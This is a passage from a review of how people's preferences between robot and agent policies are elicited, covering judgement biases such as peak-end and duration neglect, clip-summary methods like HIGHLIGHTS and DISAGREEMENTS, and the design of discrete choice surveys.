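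The spaceship rewards learned with the regret model were better after regret training, even though the answers matched regret no more often than before. With ten people per group, the improvement could be due to who happened to be in each group.

### Whether training distorts people's answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people turn their values into answers without changing the values themselves. For each rule, the answers that fitted best came from the group trained on it. This suggests that training did more than make people better at the task, because if that were its only effect, one trained group's answers should have fitted both rules best.

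Regret training may also have improved understanding. On the van task, one of 11 people trained in regret failed the comprehension and attention checks and was replaced, compared with nine of 19 in each of the other two groups. The checks therefore selected participants more heavily in those two groups than in the regret group.

A harder objection concerns people who answer from their own values. People trained to use partial return on the van task rated their agreement with the rule 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret, so many were following a rule they didn't fully accept.

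This need not mislead the engineer. If she asks a nurse which clip has the better score so far, the nurse can truthfully choose the one where the robot fetched the tray, even though she would never want it to make that detour. If the engineer fits the answer with a partial-return model, she learns that a tray is worth something. If somebody later fits the same answer with a regret model, the robot may learn that trays matter more than deliveries. Records of people's choices therefore need to include the question they were asked and any training they received.

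The risk of distortion is greater when people work out what they value while answering. For example, a nurse who has practised ignoring what happens next might come to care less about it. These experiments could not detect such a change because the researchers supplied the values and checked only whether people applied them.

Answers from people who haven't been trained aren't a neutral baseline either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed a learning system would use them, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it a norm.

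### Peaks, endings and duration

Partial return and regret both assume that people add up every step. Psychological research on extended experiences suggests that people often don't.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short films with no plot, such as penguins diving or waves breaking. Each had a short version and one about three times as long. Students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, then rated the whole film. For the pleasant films, the average rating was 49.7 out of 100 for the short versions and 52.9 for the long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across pleasant and unpleasant films, length had little effect on the ratings beyond how it changed students' feelings while watching, a pattern psychologists call duration neglect.

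According to the related peak-end rule, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final one. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman in which people judged somebody else's experience from a record of that person's discomfort, given every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. This task is closer to judging a robot. The ratings for one episode were 2, 5, 8, and for another they were 2, 5, 8, 4.

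| | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort | 15 | 19 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |

People judged the longer episode less unpleasant, although it contained everything in the shorter one plus five more minutes of discomfort. Across all the episodes, the peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variation in judgements, and duration added only 3%.

The pattern also affects what people choose for themselves. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an experiment from *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993). In one trial, people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful for most. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, most picked the longer one.

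Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from this literature. The peak-end score had a correlation of 0.58 with people's overall judgement (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), and the effect of duration was essentially zero. But the plain average of all the moments predicted judgements about as well as the peak and end did. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ignore everything except the peak and the end.

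The rule has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in three national samples in which people's time-weighted average feeling over a day best predicted how they rated the day, and endings hardly mattered. A routine delivery is probably more like an ordinary day than like holding a hand in icy water, so the rule may not apply well to it.

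### Remembered experiences and watched trajectories

Judging a robot's run, like judging a past experience, means reducing many moments to one verdict. Varey and Kahneman's results suggest that people needn't have felt the moments themselves to do this. But a person watching a robot usually has a goal in mind for it, often sees two runs close together, and may answer seconds after the runs end. None of the psychological experiments above involved judging a machine, so engineers can use them to decide what to test but not to set the weights in a model.

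Giving extra weight to the ending can also be sensible. A robot's final position shows what it can still achieve, which is why regret includes it. The van experiment can't show whether people looked at the end because they were thinking ahead or because it was the last thing they saw.

An earlier study by Fredrickson suggests that people don't always give extra weight to the last part of an experience. People talked with a new acquaintance for several hours and then rated the relationship. Their feelings during the final conversation closely matched the rating if they believed it was the last one, but not if they expected to meet again. People may therefore give less weight to the last moments of a clip that stops mid-corridor than to those of a full delivery, which has a real ending.

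Duration neglect would matter a lot in the hospital, where delivery time is one of the things the engineer wants to weigh. Suppose a six-minute and a nine-minute delivery have equally bad worst moments and equally smooth arrivals. A nurse who judges them by peak and end will be indifferent, and the engineer will conclude that she doesn't mind waiting. Playing the two videos side by side might prevent this, since she would see one robot arrive first. Printing the delivery time next to each video should also help, because *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* notes that duration can influence judgements when it becomes salient. The engineer would then have to check that the printed time hadn't made the nurse care more about speed than she does on the ward.

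## Experiments on telling policies apart from selected examples

When an engineer asks a nurse which of two delivery robots the hospital should keep, the nurse's answer depends on which clips the engineer shows her. She can't watch the robots in every situation, because just thirty yes-or-no facts about the surroundings, such as whether the lift is free, combine into more than a billion situations, and watching each for a second would take 34 years. Shao's weighted trajectory sets avoid this problem by matching a policy's average on each objective, but only for objectives listed in advance. Other researchers look for the few moments that reveal the most about an agent, the robot or program that follows the policy.

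Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, object to simply playing people a recording from the start, because much of it would be dull, like an hour of a self-driving car stuck in traffic, and viewers might stop paying attention before anything important happened. They prefer to show people something like the highlight videos that sports scouts use. Viewers may then learn nothing about situations the video leaves out, and may not realise that anything is missing.

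### Picking the important moments

HIGHLIGHTS is a program that picks these moments using the agent's Q-values. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the agent's own estimate of the total reward it will collect from now on if it takes action a in situation s. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the delivery robot is six minutes from the ward and, as before, loses 1 point for each minute and 4 for each close pass.

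| Situation | Carry on | Slow down | Stop | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | −6.0 | −6.3 | −6.6 | 0.6 |
| Visitor two metres ahead | −10.0 | −6.7 | −6.6 | 3.4 |

The visitor matters more because the wrong action there leads to a much worse outcome. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through many simulations and keeps the highest-scoring situations, each with some of the steps before and after it. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids near-identical scenes by comparing each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeping the more important of the two.

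Small changes to the formula can change what people see. Some later studies subtract the second-best Q-value instead of the worst. The visitor then scores only 0.1, because stopping and slowing down are almost equally good. The empty corridor scores 0.3, so it would be more likely to appear in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested the original rule with three players of the video game Pac-Man, which they had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The players averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people saw five clips of each of two players, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents whenever they chose the better player. Each person made these choices with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and the first clips from the recording.

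With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of choosing the better player were about 12 times as high as with the first clips and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, 12 times the odds would raise a 50% success rate to 92%, and 2.4 times the odds would raise a 70% success rate to 85%. The first clips especially misled people comparing the weakest and strongest players, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. The strongest player apparently took more risks early on, and some people expected it to lose.

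In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of identifying the better of the two weaker players were about four times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest player showed a ghost catching the player, and participants often gave that as the reason for their choice.

### Showing where two agents diverge

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent separately, which is a problem when comparing two skilled agents. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that two such agents may assign high importance to the same moments and act the same way in them. Their summaries would then look alike even if the agents behaved differently elsewhere. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't see what one agent would have done in the other's place.

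Amitai and Amir's program, DISAGREEMENTS, runs both agents in parallel. One of them, the leader, controls the simulation, and at every step the program checks which action the other agent would take. When the two actions differ, the program lets the second agent continue on its own for a few steps, records both paths, and then returns it to the leader's position. At the end, it ranks the recorded pairs of paths and displays the top few, with both agents on screen at once.

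The ranking matters because many splits are trivial. Two agents heading for a square up and to the right may take the same two steps in a different order. In the experiments, the program therefore scored each split by how far apart the agents ended up:

$$\text{importance} = |V(\text{leader's last situation}) - V(\text{other agent's last situation})|$$

V is the sum of the two agents' estimates of the reward still available from that point, after the program puts their Q-values on a common scale.

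This score leaves out any reward gained or lost during the split. If the fast robot brushes past a visitor while the careful one waits ten seconds, both may have almost the same journey left afterward, so the split scores close to zero and the nurse may never see the close pass. The regret rule in the previous section avoids this by including the reward from within the clip. The omission matters much less in a game where a collision ends play, because the collision also removes all future reward.

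### The two experiments

In their first experiment, Amitai and Amir asked 74 people to judge players of Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. An expert player averaged 110,000 points, a player with limited vision 55,000 and a mid-range player 50,000. They randomly assigned people to HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS, with five clips in each video. People could replay the videos as often as they liked before choosing the better player, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer.

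In the second experiment, 45 people used both methods to judge cars on a simulated motorway. The cars differed in priorities rather than skill. One prioritised speed and a clear lane ahead, another prioritised distance from all nearby cars, and the third prioritised speed and the right-hand lane. For each pair, people answered two questions about which car showed a trait more strongly.

| Pair | Result |
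|---|---|
| Expert and limited-vision frogs | More correct answers with DISAGREEMENTS (p < 0.001) |
| Expert and mid-range frogs | More correct answers with DISAGREEMENTS (p < 0.001) |
| Limited-vision and mid-range frogs | More correct answers with DISAGREEMENTS (p = 0.018) |
| Right-lane and distance-keeping cars | More correct answers with DISAGREEMENTS (p = 0.014) |
| Clear-lane and right-lane cars | Fewer correct answers to one question with DISAGREEMENTS, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.187) |

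The Frogger results are strong for the two pairs that include the expert. HIGHLIGHTS did poorly on those pairs even though the expert scored about twice as much as the other players. Amitai and Amir trace this to a single clip in which the expert's frog jumped back and forth between logs. One participant called it "very indecisive" and preferred the mid-range player, which seemed to have a plan. The clip was one of only five in the summary, so it gave a few hops much more weight than they have among the expert's thousands of moves.

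The third Frogger result is less secure. The limited-vision and mid-range players' averages differed by only 10%, and each average came from ten games, so the "correct" answer may be uncertain. The HIGHLIGHTS group also watched one video of each player, while the DISAGREEMENTS group watched two videos that each contained both players. The DISAGREEMENTS group therefore saw each player in ten clips instead of five, which may explain some of the improvement.

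The motorway experiment shows that either method can select misleading clips by chance. HIGHLIGHTS did badly on one question because every clip of the distance-keeping car happened to show it in the lane that the other car preferred. DISAGREEMENTS had trouble with the clear-lane car because some clips showed it alone in its lane, where it drove faster than the right-lane car and seemed to put less weight on keeping its distance.

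There is little other evidence on this question. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only two works under policy comparison.

### Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy

In both of Amitai and Amir's experiments, people were about as confident and satisfied with one method as with the other. In the Frogger experiment, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries chose the better player much less often, but were not significantly less confident in their choices. When people used both methods in the motorway experiment, most found them equally helpful, and neither was a clear favourite.

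Amir and Amir found something similar with Pac-Man. In their second experiment, people's odds of choosing the better player were about three times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. Lyu's labellers may have had the same problem, since they were about as confident with a plain interface as with one that pointed out what they had missed.

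People's confidence gives some indication of their accuracy. In the first Pac-Man experiment, people were less confident with the first clips than with HIGHLIGHTS for two of the three pairs, and they were also less accurate. They could apparently notice when a video contained little of interest, but it is much harder to notice that a lively, clear video is unrepresentative.

An engineer who asks staff whether a comparison was easy will therefore learn something about the clips, but not necessarily whether the staff judged the robots correctly. To check that, the engineer could include a few pairs of robots with a known difference, such as a deliberate fault in one of them, and count how often staff find it.

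### Summaries in words

A person who watches clips has to work out the pattern in the agent's behavior herself. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) have a language model find the pattern instead. Their program turns each step of a run into a sentence about what is nearby and what the agent does. The language model reads 50 such runs and writes ten summaries, and the program picks one that is neither too general nor too specific.

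A study of 192 people compared these text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. One agent could see well and succeeded 93% of the time, one could see only nearby squares and succeeded 77% of the time, and one moved at random. After watching two minutes of an agent's behaviour, 75.5% of people said the text described it better than the highlights did.

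People read or watched a summary of an agent, then picked that agent from three 20-second videos. They did better than chance with both formats, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, though, people who read the summary were more confident than those who watched it (p = 0.0008).

Some people liked the text because it explained why an agent acted as it did. One participant said it revealed "strategies and code", such as always turning right at a wall. But no programmer had written that rule, because the agent had learned by trial and error. The language model was given only descriptions of the agent's behaviour and rewards. The rule may describe the agent's movements well, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused them.

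To check the summaries, the researchers had graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watch the agents and write their own. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study, reports that the language model covered about 84% of the experts' points, and that its own points scored 84% for correctness, with half marks for partial matches. Every expert rejected the model's claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls", an error that a reader without the videos could not have spotted.

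Agreement with experts also can't reveal a fault that neither the experts nor the language model saw. If the delivery robot has a fault that occurs once in 500 runs, the chance of it appearing in 50 runs is 10%. HIGHLIGHTS searched 300 runs in this study, which would raise the chance to 45%, but it would still have to select the fault for the video. A text summary that describes the robot as "consistently" safe could make a nurse more certain than 50 runs justify.

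### Summaries of teams

The problem gets harder when several robots share the work and each sees only its own surroundings. Suppose two robots divide the hospital's errands in three ways:

| Share of shifts | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Laboratory | Pharmacy |
| 30% | Pharmacy | Kitchen |
| 30% | Pharmacy | Laundry |

Robots 1 and 2 each go to the pharmacy more often than anywhere else, but never together. Separate summaries of their most common behaviour would suggest that they usually go there together.

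Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise the team as a whole. Their program builds a Hasse diagram, a chart with arrows from each task to those that must follow it. Tasks with no path between them can happen in either order. For the three most common plans, people saw this information as a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about order.

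Boggess and colleagues asked twenty people questions such as whether one task always had to come before another. On average, people got 4.25 out of 6 right with the team summaries and 3.1 with separate charts for each robot (p ≤ 0.01), and took about the same time. Even though people were told how many they had got right before rating the summaries, they rated the team summaries higher only for completeness, and not for satisfaction, trust or four other qualities. The researchers suggest that people may have found the flowchart layout of the separate charts more familiar.

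In a second study, 21 people used written explanations of when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. Unlike the older explanations, the new ones included conditions that "may" apply. They helped people predict the robots' behaviour much better, and people also rated them higher on all seven qualities. So people's opinions of a summary can match how well it helps them predict behaviour, but an engineer can't count on this.

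### How much detail a summary should contain

More clips or longer descriptions give people more information but also more work. Sanneman and colleagues express this trade-off with the information bottleneck, a method for simplifying data while keeping what is needed to predict something else. Here X is a detailed description of a situation, Y is its reward, and Z is a simplified description that groups situations together. The best grouping maximises

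$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

The first term is the number of bits of information the grouping gives about the reward. The second is the grouping's complexity, which is the number of bits it retains about the original details. The penalty β sets how much complexity counts against the grouping.

Suppose the hospital has eight corridors, and the robot visits each equally often. Each of the two floors has two busy corridors with a reward of −1 and two quiet corridors with a reward of 0.

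| Description | Information about reward | Complexity | Score with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact corridor | 1 bit | 3 bits | −0.5 |
| Busy or quiet | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Upstairs or downstairs | 0 bits | 1 bit | −0.5 |
| No description | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The description "busy or quiet" gives all the information about reward with a third of the complexity. If β were above 1, even this description's complexity would outweigh the information it gives, and the best choice would be no description.

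Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities predict human understanding and workload by giving people coloured maps that grouped situations by reward. Some maps used a misleading grouping, like the one by floor, so that complexity and accuracy could vary separately. The researchers measured each map's distortion, which is the average squared error of the best possible reward predictions from it. Each person then ranked features by reward, drew the best path they could, and filled in the NASA-TLX.

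The experiments covered two domains, with 45 people in each analysis. Rewards depended on the square in a five-by-five grid in one domain, and on the colours of samples that people had to collect in the other. The table gives correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Reward | Distortion and ranking features | Distortion and best path | Complexity and workload |
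|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, changing gradually | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, changing gradually | −0.47 | Weak (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, changing in jumps | −0.40 | Weak (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

More distorted maps led to worse rankings in every case. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, and only one of the four correlations was significant. The link became significant in both domains when the researchers combined the two kinds of reward and accounted for some people reporting higher workload than others.

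The link between distortion and finding the best path was not significant in the colour domain, even in the combined analysis (p = 0.12). Some people found the best path by luck when the map gave them no useful information. The researchers also suggest that the display may have contributed. In the grid domain, the map covered the squares people had to cross, whereas in the colour domain people had to look up each sample on a separate map and then plan a route elsewhere. The bottleneck formula counts the bits in a description but not the effort people need to apply that description. Two summaries with the same content could therefore differ in difficulty, for instance if one shows the robot's speed next to the video and the other shows it on another page.

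### Recognising the better agent and preferring one

In the Frogger and Pac-Man experiments, the better agent was the one that scored more points. Amir and Amir asked people which player they wanted to play for them, but gave a bonus for picking the higher scorer. In the motorway task, people had to recognise the cars' priorities but didn't have to say which ones they shared. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) uses agents trained with six different sets of preference weights, but it also evaluates them all with a single set.

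These experiments therefore measure how well people can inspect policies, but not how hard it is to weigh one advantage against another. Amitai and Amir recognise this distinction in their example of self-driving cars, where some buyers want the safest car and others would accept a little less safety for more speed. DISAGREEMENTS could help both kinds of buyer see which car is safer and which is faster, even if they disagree about which is better.

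People's preferences between policies don't mean much unless they can tell the policies apart. Being able to tell them apart isn't enough, though, because clips that make two robots easy to distinguish can mislead people about how much the robots differ.

Suppose the fast robot saves one minute on every delivery but makes one extra close pass per 100 deliveries. With the earlier weights, it is better by

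$$1 - 0.01 \times 4 = 0.96$$

points per delivery. A summary of high-stakes moments would concentrate on encounters with visitors and might include that close pass, while the saved minutes would be spread over journeys that the summary leaves out. A nurse with exactly these weights could correctly identify the fast robot as less cautious and then reject it. The engineer would conclude that she cares far more about safety than she does.

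Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give it too much or too little weight. A caption such as "about once in 100 deliveries" or a table of average outcomes would help here, although the nurse would then have to combine a vivid scene with a small number.

### When the agent's own estimates choose the clips

HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own estimates of what is important, so a flaw in those estimates can keep the situations where it matters out of the summary. Suppose a robot's camera can't detect visitors on crutches. Its Q-values with such a visitor ahead are the same as in an empty corridor, so the state gets an importance of 0.6 instead of 3.4. The summary leaves out the visitor and shows moments that the robot recognises as risky, where it probably behaves well. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognise situations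 that people would consider important. They suspect this is one reason people saw little benefit in the highlights of the less trained Pac-Man agents.

DISAGREEMENTS offers some protection because it finds splits by comparing actions. If the other robot detects the visitor and stops, the program records a split, whatever the first robot's estimates are. But the ranking still uses both robots' estimates. And if neither robot can detect crutches, there may be no split.

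Putting the estimates on a common scale can also give one agent more influence. One version of DISAGREEMENTS divides each agent's Q-values by that agent's largest Q-value. Suppose both robots have ordinary values between 0 and 10, but the first also has a value of 1,000 for one very rare situation. After the division, the first robot's ordinary values lie between 0 and 0.01, and the second robot's lie between 0 and 1. The second robot's estimates then almost entirely determine which splits the nurse sees.

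A more basic problem is that Q-values contain information that the policy doesn't. Multiplying all the gaps between Q-values in doorways by 100 won't change the behavior of an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, but it will fill the agent's HIGHLIGHTS summary with doorways. Two robots that behave identically could therefore have completely different summaries, and a nurse could prefer one to the other. Such differences could arise by accident during training, or a manufacturer who supplied both the robot and its Q-values could create them deliberately. None of these experiments tested how much this changes people's choices.

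A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes selection methods that don't use Q-values and instead choose demonstrations from which a learner could work out the agent's reward. These methods need a model of how the viewer learns. Amitai and Amir cite work by Lage and colleagues in which people predicted agents' behaviour less well than the assumed learners did, often because the people thought about the situations differently.

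The information bottleneck has a related weakness when the engineer wants to learn the nurse's values. It keeps the details that predict the robot's reward. If that reward treats all visitors alike, the simplified description will group visitors on crutches with everyone else, so the nurse won't see the difference and can't object to it.

Amir and Amir suggest combining importance estimates from several agents, which would help if the agents overlooked different situations. An engineer could also ask staff which situations worry them, search the recordings for those, and add a few randomly chosen clips. Random clips did worse than HIGHLIGHTS at helping people identify the better Pac-Man player, but their selection doesn't depend on the agent's own estimates.

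## Surveys that present policies as tables of outcomes

An engineer who doubts that any set of clips is representative can instead give the nurse a table of average outcomes, with a column for each robot and a row for each outcome. She doesn't have to watch any clips, and if the averages come from thousands of simulated deliveries, they include even rare faults. But she still has to make the trade-offs, and each additional row on which the robots differ gives her another outcome to weigh.

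Economists use tables like these in discrete choice experiments, surveys that infer people's values from their choices. Each row of the table is an attribute, which takes one of several levels in each option. Researchers usually use a logit model to estimate how much weight people give the attributes. For two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. *Public preferences for policies promoting a healthy diet* asked people to choose between two policy packages with seven attributes, then between the package they had picked and no policy at all. The second question let people reject both packages.

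### Allocating critical-care beds

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to compare whole policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients get critical-care beds when beds are scarce. The researchers generated 25 policies at random. Each was a small decision tree that scored patients by age and days spent waiting, and the patients with the highest scores got the beds. The researchers simulated every policy on British data from April to July 2020 and put the results in a table.

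| Outcome | Numbers per policy |
|---|---|
| Life-years saved | 1 |
| Overall chance of survival | 1 |
| Chance of survival in each of six age groups | 6 |
| Chance of getting a bed in each of six age groups | 6 |

Participants imagined that they worked in a hospital in May 2020. In each question, they saw two policies side by side and either chose the one they preferred or said they were indifferent. Ten questions used random pairs, and ten used pairs selected by a method called robust query selection. About half the participants got the random pairs first, and everyone solved three unrelated puzzles between the two sets.

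The researchers recruited 250 people and kept 193 after removing careless or repeated responses. The questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average, which leaves less than 19 seconds for each comparison of 28 numbers. The filter kept anyone who averaged at least three seconds per question after the first, so some people can't have read all the numbers. The main result held under a stricter cut-off of five seconds, but that is still very little time to read 28 numbers.

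### Choosing questions for the worst case

Information gain favours questions that narrow down the weights. Robust query selection looks instead at the policy the engineer will eventually recommend, and prepares for the least helpful answer and the least favourable weights:

$$\max_{\text{question}}\;\min_{\text{answer}}\;\max_{\text{policy } x}\;\min_{\text{weights } w}\; w\cdot x$$

The last minimum covers only weights that fit the answers so far. Suppose the engineer scores three robots from 0 to 1 on speed and safety, and the nurse gives safety a weight of s and speed a weight of 1 − s. A fast robot scores 1 on speed and 0 on safety, so it is worth 1 − s to her. A careful robot scores 0 on speed and 1 on safety, so it is worth s. A middling robot scores 0.45 on both, so it is worth 0.45 whatever s is. Before she answers any questions, only the middling robot is guaranteed to be worth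 more than zero.

| Question | Answer | What it implies | Best recommendation | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or careful? | Fast | s is at most 0.5 | Fast | 0.50 |
| | Careful | s is at least 0.5 | Careful | 0.50 |
| Fast or middling? | Fast | s is at most 0.55 | Fast or middling | 0.45 |
| | Middling | s is at least 0.55 | Careful | 0.55 |

The engineer should ask about the fast and careful robots, because either answer raises the guarantee to 0.5. The other question might not raise it at all. If all values of s are equally likely and the nurse makes no mistakes, the two questions yield 1 bit and 0.99 bits, so there would be little difference between them in information gain.

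The method also tolerates mistakes, because it keeps weights that contradict some of the answers as long as the total contradiction stays within a limit. A single wrong answer does less damage than in Shao's binary search. To avoid making people wait, Johnston and colleagues computed the best next question in advance for each of nearly 30,000 possible sequences of answers.

### One more policy comparison

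After the 20 questions, each participant compared two recommended policies, one based on the robust questions and the other on the random questions. About 20% were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were the same. Of the other 155 people, 94 (61%) preferred the robust recommendation and 61 (39%) preferred the random one (p < 0.01). Johnston and colleagues report the difference between these shares as a 21% advantage. Among all participants, just under half preferred the robust recommendation.

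This is a fair way to compare two methods when nobody knows people's true weights, but the test was another table of the same kind. A participant who had looked only at life-years would probably do so again. A method that had learned her shortcut would then pass the test, even if she would have cared about the other 13 rows had she read them. The final question also can't show whether either policy was her favourite among the 25.

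Johnston and colleagues note that 128 of the 193 people gave a sequence of robust-question answers that nobody else gave, and take this as a sign that values varied. But mistakes in answering would also produce unique sequences, even among people with identical values. A stronger test would compare the learned weights with decisions people make outside the survey. Such evidence is scarce, and *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* lists the lack of it as one barrier to using discrete choice experiments in healthcare decisions.

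### Fewer differences, and easier to find

Johnston's tables were unusually long. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies*, a review of 50 studies, found a median of five attributes and 12 questions. *Using stated preference methods to design gender-affirming long-acting PrEP programs* follows a common recommendation of four to six attributes and nine to 16 questions. In a 2016 meta-analysis of response rates, summarised on the blog Healthcare Economist, Watson, Becker and de Bekker-Grob advise researchers who want to reduce respondents' mental effort to focus on the number of attributes.

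Researchers can also keep all the rows but give both options the same level on some of them, which they call overlap. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults. In each of 21 questions, people chose between two states of health, described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, each at one of five levels. Some versions gave both states the same level on three of the five rows in every question, and some used colour, either darker purple for worse levels or a highlight on the rows that differed.

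| Version | Dropped out during the choices | Relative consistency | "I could easily choose", from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, no colour | 13.7% | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| No overlap, purple | 9.8% | 0.76 | 4.1 |
| Overlap, no colour | 9.6% | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Overlap, highlighting | 8.2% | 1.23 | 4.2 |
| Overlap, purple | 7.3% | 1.25 | 4.4 |

Relative consistency multiplies the value difference in the logit formula. If people picked the better state 73% of the time in the plain version, they would pick it about 79% of the time with overlap alone and about 84% with both overlap and purple.

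Colour alone kept more people in the survey but didn't make their choices more consistent. Colour may help people find the differences between policies but not weigh them. When all five rows differ, people have little to find and a lot to weigh, whereas with overlap, colour helps them find the two rows that differ. Overlap itself leaves people less to find and less to weigh, so the experiment can't completely separate the two tasks. Keeping more people in the survey also affects whose values it measures, because those who left tended to be older and slightly less educated.

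Himmler, Soekhai and colleagues (2020), in *What works better for preference elicitation among older people?*, randomly assigned 469 people aged 65 or over to one of three formats, all describing well-being with nine attributes. One group compared two columns, with five identical rows and purple shading. The other two groups picked the best and worst items from a single list, with or without shading. The two-column comparison was the least demanding, although it showed twice as many entries. In the best-worst lists, shading led some people to choose by colour, which the researchers tested for by reversing the shades in one repeated question. No group compared two columns without identical rows and shading, so the result favours a well-designed comparison over a list but provides little evidence about comparisons in general.

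The number of questions seems to matter less than their content, at least up to about 20. Jonker's participants showed no sign of fatigue over 21 questions, perhaps because the survey broke them up with a few unrelated ones. Without overlap, people were least consistent in the first three questions, while they were still learning the task. In *Does the number of choice sets matter?*, Bech, Kjaer and Lauridsen (2011) gave 1,053 people five, nine or 17 questions. Response rates did not differ, though answers were somewhat noisier with 17 questions than with five. In *How much is too much?*, the number of questions Swedish households received about power cuts had no significant effect on how much they were willing to pay to avoid the cuts.

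Answers to these surveys can still be unreliable. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, which covered eight attributes, people who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only 57.9% of the time. Random answers would have matched nearly half the time, because people had two programmes to choose from and rarely used the opt-out.

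When a decision involves many attributes, researchers can show a few at a time. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* identifies 14 attributes that matter to patients and shows four per question. People may guess at the attributes left out, as a nurse might assume that a faster robot is also less safe. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* shows five of eight attributes in the table and prints the other three above it, each fixed at the same level for every treatment.

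### Statistical and response efficiency

A set of questions has high statistical efficiency if its answers would pin down the weights precisely, given a fixed amount of noise. Response efficiency concerns the noise itself. *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment* quotes a definition by Johnson and colleagues, who describe it as measurement error from inattention and other influences of the setting. (Jonker and colleagues use the term behavioural efficiency for a similar idea.)

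More statistically efficient questions are also harder to answer, because a question in which every row differs gives information about every weight but requires the person to weigh every row. Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, ran 44 experiments on two kinds of product, varying the number of attributes and how far apart the levels were. People answered less consistently as statistical efficiency rose, whatever the number of attributes. The most statistically efficient design can therefore lose some or all of its advantage when people answer it.

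Jonker's results allow a rough estimate of the balance. With three of five rows identical, each question bears on two attributes instead of five, so an average attribute gets 40% as much coverage. But in a logit model, when choices are close, the information in an answer grows with the square of consistency. Compared with the plain version, the information per question about an average attribute is therefore

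$$\frac{2}{5}\times\left(\frac{\text{consistency with overlap}}{\text{consistency without}}\right)^2$$

On these assumptions, this comes to 0.71 for overlap alone, a loss of nearly a third of the information, and 1.11 for overlap with purple, so adding colour more than makes up for the loss. The estimate does not include the lower dropout rate, which also favours overlap. Jonker and colleagues suspect that three identical rows out of five is too many, and that a design with less overlap would need fewer people.

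Collecting more answers can reduce noise, but more answers of the same kind won't correct a shortcut, such as a nurse always picking the robot with fewer close passes. With overlap, some questions show two robots with the same number of close passes, so the nurse has to look at another row. In Jonker, Donkers and colleagues' *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, people considered about three of the five attributes when the survey used either overlap or colour coding, and about four when it used both.

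### How comparing changes what seems important

A table of outcomes may change how much weight a person gives each outcome, even if she reads every row. Sela, Berger and Nardini (2013), in the unpublished manuscript *How Tradeoffs Shrink Attribute Hierarchy*, report four experiments in which making trade-offs led people to distinguish less between important and trivial attributes. They argue that a trade-off draws attention to what a person must give up, which makes every attribute seem more important, with the largest increase for trivial ones. People also found the choice harder and were less satisfied with the experience.

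Suppose that, on a standardised scale, the nurse gives safety a weight of 10 and quietness a weight of 2, and that comparing robots pulls both weights halfway towards their average, to 8 and 4. One robot is a unit safer than another but three units louder. The safer robot is better by 10 − 6 = 4 points under her original weights, but worse by 12 − 8 = 4 points under the shifted ones.

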